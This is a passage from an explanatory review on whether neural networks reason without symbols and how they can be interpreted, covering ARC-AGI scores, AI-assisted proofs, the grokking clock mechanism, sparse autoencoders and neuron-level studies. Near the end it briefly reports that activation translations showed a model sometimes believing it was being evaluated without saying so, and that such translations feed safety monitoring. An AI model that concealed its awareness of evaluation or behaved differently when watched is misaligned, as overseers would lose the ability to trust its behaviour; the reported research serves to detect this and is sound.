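The researchers then added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The problem adds that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and by 17.5 for o1-preview, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model.

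Sensitivity to names and numbers suggests that a model isn't applying a rule, because a rule works the same way whatever names and numbers it is given. The kiwi mistake is less clear evidence for the symbolic side, because even a program that adds and subtracts perfectly needs someone to decide that the size of a kiwi doesn't matter.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) instead used letter puzzles, such as working out that if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". When they reordered the alphabet, GPT models got worse, while people did about as well as before. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the altered puzzles also require counting through an unfamiliar list, and that GPT-4 could solve them when it could write and run code. They took this to mean that the model understood the puzzles but was bad at counting. A critic could answer that keeping track of positions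 in a new order is part of abstract reasoning, and that the model needed a symbolic tool to do it.

### Two verdicts in 2025

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that networks now show the behaviour that psychologists once took as evidence of symbols in the human mind. Lake was thus reassessing a debate to which he had contributed evidence on both sides. The article considers three abilities:

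| Ability | Evidence in networks | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Combining familiar parts | The 2023 meta-learning results, and feats such as a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes | Misspellings or a change of tone can change a language model's behaviour |
| Producing new structures | About 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure found in no training sentence | Many networks struggle with sequences longer than those in training |
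| Learning from few examples | Networks trained by meta-learning can learn artificial languages from small samples | Language models train on trillions of words, whereas people need perhaps 10 to 100 million |

Griffiths and colleagues judge networks by the standard that people meet, which is lower than that of a perfect symbol system. People get lost in deeply nested sentences and tend to misjudge an argument's logic when they have strong beliefs about its conclusion. Similar errors in networks would show that they lack compositionality only if these errors showed the same about people.

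They accept that logic and grammar may be the best description of the problems a mind has to solve, but deny that success at those problems shows that the mind manipulates symbols, because networks succeed too. They also allow that networks might succeed by implementing a symbolic system, which only studying the networks' internal workings could settle. Some of their evidence is informal, including the poem about primes.

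In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks still lack human-like systematicity. They rely mainly on a reanalysis of Lake and Baroni's 2023 network, which was tested on 200 episodes whose combinations of rules did not appear in the 100,000 training episodes. But two rules can differ only in the word they use, as when "fep" means "twice" in one episode and a different word means "twice" in another. When Woydt and colleagues ignored such differences, they found that 179 of the 200 test episodes used a combination of operations that also occurred in training. The network may therefore have learned a set of patterns and filled in the words for each episode.

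They also ran each test question ten times. In the three worst episodes, the network was right only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the worst of these, it kept confusing the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". The examples contained the word for "twice" only once, in a phrase that also contained the word for "thrice", but a careful reader could still have worked out its meaning. Because these are the worst 3 episodes out of 200, they prove that the network has lapses but don't show how common they are. The finding about repeated patterns is more damaging because it weakens the original evidence for generalization. Still, attaching new words to familiar operations is a modest form of systematicity.

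The two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. Griffiths and colleagues ask whether behaviour still separates networks from people, and draw on many kinds of model. Woydt and colleagues ask whether a training method reliably produces systematic rules, and test one small network that must answer in a single pass and cannot check its guesses against the examples. They consider this a major weakness of the design, and call training language models to reason in steps an important breakthrough. They also think that networks need internal symbolic representations, and cite research that has found some. Their position is compatible with later networks reasoning well, if those networks have developed something like symbols.

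### Puzzles without instructions

The AI researcher François Chollet started the ARC-AGI series of tests to measure reasoning about unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out.

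In 2025, the best entry in the annual competition scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed several models that scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and at least 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which crowd workers averaged 64% on one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, though almost every puzzle was solved by at least one worker.

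The results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how much the model can remember. In the standard setup, a model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. Another setup also preserves its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. The figures for the standard setup come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
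| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

An earlier model's low scores had looked like a failure of reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. In one game where no leading model on the official list had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with these settings. The network's weights were the same with and without them, so at least in that game, what the model had lacked was memory.

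### Open problems in mathematics

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and confirmed that the steps were valid. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). The proof is therefore evidence of what a network can contribute when it works with an expert.

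Other results involved much less guidance per problem. In October 2026, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and released results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and that each took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT Pro. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Most of the 32 were resolved in a wave of AI results.

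Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, which are single cases in which a conjecture fails. Finding one can require more searching than abstract thought, whereas a general proof has to cover every case, like the "for every x" in the zebra rule. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a similar share, about a fifth, of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

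These achievements are hard to reconcile with the claim that networks cannot reason abstractly. But they are weak evidence that the networks are reliable, because a mathematician can discard a hundred failed attempts and keep the one that works.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured reliability directly. They wrote 136 easy questions and three variants of each, changing the names, the order of clauses or the picture. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. To make the test difficult for AI, they kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong.

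They collected six answers to every version and calculated the probability that a model would get all four versions right on four tries each. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to one version and none to the other three. It is right on 23 of 24 answers, or 96%. But four answers picked at random from the six for that version are all correct only a third of the time, so its consistency score on that question is 33%.

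The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and averaged 86% for consistency. If a model that was right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get all sixteen answers right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher, so the mistakes cluster on particular questions. This also suggests that these models handle most changes of names and wording, since a model that depended on familiar wording would do badly across many groups of variants.

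People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed any that more than one of four people got wrong. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no figure for how consistent people were.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included pictures. Extra time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. In another test of visual reasoning, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of failures to perception, 41% to inferring what a picture only implies, and 5% to abstract reasoning. Both tests contain many pictures, so we can't use them to estimate how errors divide across everything people ask of AI.

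A lack of symbols is a poor explanation for mistakes about pictures. Counting mugs is easy for a program that already has a list of them, but getting from pixels to that list is hard, and Harnad gave that job to neural networks because symbol systems could not do it. Some of the remaining quarter or so of wrong answers could still be failures to follow rules, since Kelly and colleagues included tasks such as manipulating symbols without regard to their meaning.

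### Symbols outside the network

Marcus thinks the recent progress vindicates the symbolic side. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he pointed out that leading systems had started to write and run computer code, and that they did better with such tools than without them. A program is a symbol system in Harnad's sense, so these systems are hybrids of the kind Marcus had long recommended.

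He is right that many of the strongest systems are hybrids. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open language model that write a program for each grid puzzle, run it on the examples and revise it. For the games, the agents test guesses about the rules and store confirmed rules and useful scripts in files. They scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes these scores to many complementary choices in design and training, so they don't measure what the programs alone contributed.

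Purely symbolic systems have done far worse. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built one that searches for short programs to explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The network had scored 24% in 2025, though on a different set of puzzles. The symbolic system and the network each seem to have solved some puzzles that the other missed.

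The case for outside symbols is strongest for long chains of reasoning, where small errors build up. A network that got only one line in a million wrong would make about 17 mistakes in a proof of 17 million lines. Lean catches such errors because it applies explicit rules to the form of each step. Some precise check is almost certainly necessary for proofs this long, but human mathematicians make mistakes in long proofs too. A checker tests whether a step is valid, but someone or something else has to think of the step.

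Networks also reason well without these tools. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no access to search or code. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's 2024 systems reached the silver-medal standard using Lean and other formal methods. In 2025, a version of its Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard working entirely in ordinary language. The later model was better in many other ways, so comparing the results can't isolate the effect of Lean, but the 2025 result shows that a network could write difficult proofs without a proof checker.

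OpenAI's 372 results are less informative about this than they seem. Leech and colleagues found that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. But a model could find a proof in ordinary language and then translate it into Lean, or use code during its search and then write the proof in English. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the problems.

Tool use is also hard to treat as evidence against networks, because in these systems the network writes the program. To solve a new puzzle, it has to combine loops, conditions and variables in an order that suits that puzzle, which also tests compositionality. A Python interpreter would not have made the networks Lake and Baroni tested on SCAN good reasoners. So tool use supports the claim that hybrids are more reliable than networks alone, but it counts against the stronger claim that networks can't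 handle symbolic structure.

### Symbols inside the network, or none

If success doesn't depend on outside tools, the network might have developed internal mechanisms that work like symbols. The best direct evidence for this comes from simple tasks such as ABA patterns, where Yang and colleagues found attention heads that pass on abstract roles. Assuming that a network uses similar mechanisms to prove a deep theorem would be a large extrapolation.

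ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example of symbols that are neither fully outside the network nor fully inside it. When GPT-6 Astra played an unfamiliar game, it wrote down the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. The shorthand has the meaningful expressions of a symbol system but not the explicit rules for manipulating them, since the network itself infers what follows from its notes. The notes could be essential to its success, or they could partly record decisions it reached in some other way. An experimenter could test this by altering a rule in the notes and checking whether the next moves change to match.

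Some networks succeed without tools or written notes. A network with only about 7 million weights, described in a paper that ARC Prize honoured in 2025, scored around 45% on ARC-AGI-1 by repeatedly revising its answer. A system that wrote programs reached up to 52% on the same test. Another network scored between 20% and 34% after training only on the puzzle it was solving. Faisal reports that by December 2026, a network of 76 million weights trained from scratch had scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, more than the previous year's winning entry.

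These scores show that such abilities don't require a large store of human text and code, but they don't show whether the networks contain anything like variables. Some of Li and Webb's networks completed new ABA patterns while hardly using abstract roles, so generalizing to new words doesn't always require symbols. Such solutions might fail on harder tasks, though.

Symbol systems may contribute a good deal even to a language model that works without tools. Griffiths and colleagues point out that its training data include computer code and mathematics, and that developers use symbolic checkers to mark its answers while it learns to reason. Marcus could reasonably count this as another contribution from the symbolic side. But people also learn arithmetic and algebra from teachers who mark their answers. The claim that abstract reasoning requires an explicit semantic model concerns what a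 reasoner must have while reasoning, and a network that learned from a proof checker doesn't necessarily contain such a model.

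## Can a network be understood without finding symbols in it?

The second step of the critics' argument is that explaining a system requires an explicit semantic model. A good test of this claim is a small network that researchers have explained in unusual detail. It adds numbers by rotating points around a circle, and the explanation is mostly school trigonometry.

### Adding on a clock face

On a 12-hour dial, 9 + 5 = 2. Each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full circle plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12.

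In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorized these pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed learning grokking.

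Each number entered the network as an arbitrary token, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7. Training arranged the numbers in circles. The network represents a number by the cosine and sine of an angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and it adds two angles A and B using these identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

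For 9 + 5 on the ordinary dial, cos 270° is 0, sin 270° is −1, cos 150° is −0.87 and sin 150° is 0.5. The first identity gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network then has to turn the angle back into a number. For every possible answer, with angle C, it computes

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) · cos C + sin(A + B) · sin C

This is 1 if the answer is right and lower if it is wrong. On the ordinary dial, 2 scores 1, 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

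With 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2° apart, so the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network avoids such near-ties by using five circles. Moving up by one number is a turn of 14 × 3.2° on the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 3.2° on the others. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, for a total of 5. If all the circles count equally, the next number scores about −2.

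Several tests support this account. Nanda and colleagues found that, for the first circle, the output weights read something close to 44.6 · cos A · cos B − 43.6 · sin A · sin B from the hidden layer, which is the first identity multiplied by about 44. When they replaced the network's final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, its error on unseen pairs fell by about 80%. The network did no better than chance without the five circles, but removing everything at the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. What the formula leaves out therefore seems to be mostly noise.

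The explanation also helped them understand the sudden improvement during training. They measured the circles separately and found that the rotation method had been growing steadily while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped later, as training removed the memorized answers.

Other networks do the same sums differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes a second method, called "pizza" to distinguish it from the "clock", and notes that one network can use several methods in parallel. Researchers also disagreed about networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one team thought these networks used a generalized form of rotation, and another found a different method in networks trained under identical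 conditions. So a good explanation of one network may be wrong for another that gives the same answers.

#### Multiplication looked worse than it was

Researchers who looked for the same circles in networks that multiply found a mixture of all frequencies, which suggested that the networks used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this mixture to the researchers' analysis, which used a mathematical tool suited to addition. The version suited to multiplication revealed a few clean frequencies.

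A small example shows why. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except 0 before they repeat:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 6 by 4 modulo 7, we can write both numbers as powers of 3 and add their exponents, 3 and 4, on a clock face with six hours. The sum is 1, so the answer is 3 to the power of 1, which is 3. This is correct because 24 is 3 more than a multiple of 7. Arranging the numbers by exponent turns multiplication into addition on a clock face, and the network had learned to do this modulo 113. The network did not change between the two analyses, so at least some of its opacity came from the coordinates people had chosen.

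#### A semantic model without symbols

A point on a circle is not an arbitrary token, because moving the point for 9 would make the network's sums wrong. A programmer, by contrast, can rename "Stripes" to S without affecting the zebra program. The network also contains no string of tokens that states the trigonometric identities. Its inner workings are therefore not a symbol system by Harnad's definition, though its inputs and outputs are tokens.

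However, the identities come close to being an explicit semantic model. Their parts stand for identifiable things, namely angles, and combine by a rule that people can state. Someone could also translate the network into logic by listing all 12,769 sums, but the list would explain much less than the identities.

### Counting characters along a curve

A network that only adds is an easy case. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) found similar geometry in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, by studying how it determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text.

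In one prompt, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 with the space, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46. People can see when they are running out of room, but a language model receives only a list of numbers that stand for pieces of text.

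The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. The researchers suggest that the curve is a compromise, because giving every count its own dimension would waste space, while a straight line would not keep the counts distinct enough. A linear probe predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985), so someone who used only the probe might have concluded that the model represents the count along a straight line.

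The model represents the width of the line on another curve. Some attention heads rotate one against the other so that the two curves match best when a certain number of characters remain, much as cos(A + B − C) peaks at the right answer. Several heads with different offsets together give a good estimate of that number. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a straight boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

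To test this, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count after "called" by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for a different count, a method similar to the one Li and Webb used to swap roles. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model started a new line. Removing those dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token should have been a line break. They also found "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt the counting.

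The result explains a real skill in a large model in terms of curves and rotations. But it took a lot of work and depended on knowing which quantity to look for. Gurnee and colleagues expect the approach to be much harder for concepts that don't lie along an obvious scale.

### Features as directions

Most attempts to explain whole networks have used a simpler geometry, in which each feature is a direction in the space of activations. To measure how strongly a feature is present, we multiply the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, and add up the results.

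Under the hypothesis of superposition, a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Suppose that a layer has only two numbers and has to represent three features:

- striped = (1, 0)
- metallic = (−0.5, 0.87)
- wet = (−0.5, −0.87)

Something that is only striped has the activation (1, 0), which gives readings of 1 for striped and −0.5 for each of the others. If the network turns negative readings into 0, the answer is exactly right. Something striped and metallic has the activation (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for those two properties drop to about 0.5. If something has all three properties, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. It also makes single units hard to label, because the first number in the activation helps represent all three features.

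Researchers have tried to separate such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation h as a long list z, in which most entries are 0:

z = f(W·h + b)

ĥ = V·z + c

Again, f turns negative numbers into 0. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to keep ĥ close to h and the sum of the entries in z small. Each entry should then correspond to one feature, which a person or another model can label from the texts that activate it.

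These lists are useful for exploring a model, but they have known faults. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing h with ĥ at a single layer usually made a language model perform like one with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the training. The autoencoders of that time evidently lost much of what the model used.

Sparse autoencoders, probes and even some causal methods can also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares this to a study in which standard brain-scan software appeared to detect responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. A readable label for a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network learned that feature, unless the same method fails on an untrained network.

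A list of directions can also needlessly break up something simple. The autoencoder-like tool that Gurnee and colleagues used split the single curve of character counts into ten features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. They call the extra pieces a "complexity tax". T-Tech's *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* reports that automatic labels for similar features in open models often miss those features' role in counting.

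### Reading single neurons

Superposition seemed to make studying the network's own neurons pointless, since many of them responded to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Late in 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay Cammarata published in October 2026, proposes that the classic examples were misread. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review's account of the essay says that the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version, which was the same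 size and used the same training data.

For language models, Cammarata looked at each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of these had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Three years earlier, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

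The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as a neuron branching out into related territory, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs. The neuron's history shows how the two meanings are related, but anyone using the label still has to know both.

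#### What a neuron adds

Work at Anthropic avoids some of this difficulty by studying a neuron's effect on the rest of the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) relies on the fact that a neuron in a language model always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running state. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron's vector pushes the model towards the word "John". The neuron is active in a text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about John the Evangelist. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes two unrelated subjects, but it pushes the model towards the same word in both cases.

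To find out what each vector contributes, they used the J-lens, which estimates how a small change in the middle of a model would affect its later output, averaged over many positions in many texts. They then tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to that fact.

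This is better evidence than a collection of texts that activate a neuron, because it includes interventions. However, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the text add enough noise to corrupt the J-lens's average, and propose a version that discards the worst readings.

#### How many neurons does one word take?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested Cammarata's view on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Another model used these descriptions to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is a fairly easy test. In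 a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the first test to 23 open models, and measured how many neurons each model must keep for every token if its error is to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But because the larger models have so many more neurons, the number they needed still rose:

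| Family | Size in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These counts are consistent with the finding that most neurons have a clear function, but they show why that may not be enough to understand a network. Even with perfect labels, an account of how the largest Gemma 3 model chose one token would involve some 286,000 active parts and their effects on one another. This may be why reactions to Cammarata's essay differed so much. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, and Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch.

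Neurons with known functions can be useful even without a complete explanation of the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons that might detect harmful text. These neurons generally detected it better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

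### Translating activations into sentences

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its original goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult, but that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such translations, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

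One method of translation is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for a close match, on the theory that the second copy can reconstruct the activation only if the description contains much of the same information.

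During tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed someone was evaluating it but did not say so. The researchers supported this with other methods, which was necessary because the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true. If the first copy always wrote "zebra" for horses and "horse" for zebras, and the second copy learned to reverse the mistake, the reconstruction would be perfect even though every description was wrong. Both copies start out as ordinary language models, which makes such a private code less likely, but a high reconstruction score can't rule it out.

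### Whose symbols are they?

All these explanations contain symbols because people explain things in words and formulas, but the systems they describe need not contain any. A slide rule multiplies two numbers by adding one length to another. The formula log a + log b = log ab explains why this works, but the mechanism uses only lengths, and the printed numbers are there for the user. Similarly, "the angles add up" can correctly explain the clock network even though nothing in the network corresponds to the word "angles" or to a plus sign.

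A defender of step 2 could reply that a description may explain a system only if their structures match, and that perhaps only a symbolic system has the right structure. Two recent proposals help to test this reply because both require an explanation to be more than a readable label.

#### An explanation that matches the parts

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, require an explanation to fit both how a model is built and what it does. They call the model's parts and their connections its syntax, and the functions that the parts compute its semantics. The main condition is

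I_S = I_C ∘ ·

The double brackets stand for the step from a part to the function it computes. I_C explains that function by its behaviour, and I_S explains the part directly, by its place in the structure. The condition is that the two explanations must agree. In the clock network, for example, we might trace the connections and label one part "adds two angles". If we then give it 270° and 150°, it should produce 60°.

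The condition excludes explanations based only on behaviour, which could describe a network that had memorized every sum in the same terms as one that adds by rotating points. It also excludes explanations that label parts of a network without checking what those parts do.

An explanation can meet this condition and still be useless, since "a mathematical function" is a true description of every part. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require each description to contain enough detail to reconstruct the part's function within a chosen margin of error. They prefer the shortest explanation that passes. The cosine formula meets this standard well, at least for the network's final scores. The neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested meet it less well, because a reconstruction that repairs 73% of the damage omits a good deal.

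The framework does not require symbols inside the network. The parts can be layers, attention heads or anything else that computes a function, and a simple linear model counts as fully interpretable. "Syntax" means a diagram that the researcher draws. If the parts look entangled in the first diagram, the researcher can redraw it, as long as the new diagram represents the same function.

The framework does require that the network divide into parts people can describe separately. A network might have no such division, or only one with far too many parts, which would make it hard to explain. Compositional structure would partly solve this problem, but the clock network has compositional structure and computes with angles.

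#### Knowing what a system believes

David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that we most want to know what an AI system believes, what it wants and how probable it thinks something is. These states are propositional, meaning that their objects are whole propositions, such as "someone is testing the system". He proposes "thought logging" as a goal, meaning a running record of all the relevant propositional states.

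Lists of features fall short of this goal. In Feng and Steinhardt's prompts, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A tool that output "Alice, Bob, France, Thailand" would identify every concept correctly, but it wouldn't show who lives where or whether the model believed the statements or was only repeating them. A natural language autoencoder can at least produce a whole sentence, such as "The model believes it is taking a test."

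For Fodor, believing something meant having a sentence-like symbol for it in the mind, so a propositional explanation would require symbols in the system. But people also attribute beliefs without assuming this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how the designer of one chess program said that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful and predictive, although no line of the rival program contained such a rule. The tendency came from many other rules working together.

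The chess program is a favourable example because it has only one tendency to describe. A system that can believe either that Alice lives in France and Bob in Thailand, or the reverse, needs different internal states for the two cases. If it can do this for any names and countries, it probably needs some general way to bind a person to a place. Feng and Steinhardt's tags do this with continuous vectors, and Smolensky's tensor products do it with grids of numbers in which no word appears separately. So the propositional demand requires the network's internal states to keep track of relations, but symbols in Harnad's strict sense are only one way to do this.

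Researchers could use the same structure to check a translation. If an autoencoder describes a model's state as "Alice lives in France", they could exchange the two countries' tags and translate the state again. A faithful description should now have Alice living in Thailand.

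## Are explicitly symbolic systems easier to understand?

Researchers have explained a neural network that adds by rotating points, so a system doesn't need to contain symbols to be explained. Symbols might still make explanation easier. Decision trees, rule lists and causal diagrams have parts with readable names, and many people recommend them over neural networks for that reason. But the names may help more than the symbols themselves, and the usual examples are very small.

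### A diagram without its labels

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made this argument in 2022, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He starts with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes stand for events and whose arrows show which events influence which. In his example, the season affects how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

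Leaving the season aside, suppose it rains on 20% of days, the sprinkler runs on 30% regardless of the rain, and the pavement is wet whenever either happens. The pavement is dry on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of days and wet on 44%. If we find it wet, the chance that it rained is 0.20 / 0.44, or about 45%. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the chance drops back to 20%, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water.

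This matches common sense so well that the diagram seems self-explanatory, but the calculation uses only the numbers and the arrows. If a programmer replaces "rain" with X2 and "sprinkler" with X3, the program still computes 45% and 20%. Wentworth points out that the same diagram could describe someone's sleep, with the season affecting exercise and bedroom temperature, both of these affecting sleep, and sleep affecting the next day's work. Using random strings for names makes the program much harder to understand without changing its behavior.

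Wentworth describes interpretability as the task of connecting a system's internal parts to things outside it, such as by finding that a neuron reliably responds to trees. The equivalent task for a symbolic system is to cover up the label "tree" and work out what the node stands for. Wentworth argues that we are no better at this than at interpreting neurons. The label records what a programmer wanted the node to represent, but a learned concept can stop matching its label.

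McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized researchers who named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". According to *wishful mnemonics* (2023), which takes the passage from an essay by Melanie Mitchell, he thought that such a name begs the question and can mislead many people, "most prominently" the researcher. He proposed calling the program's main loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

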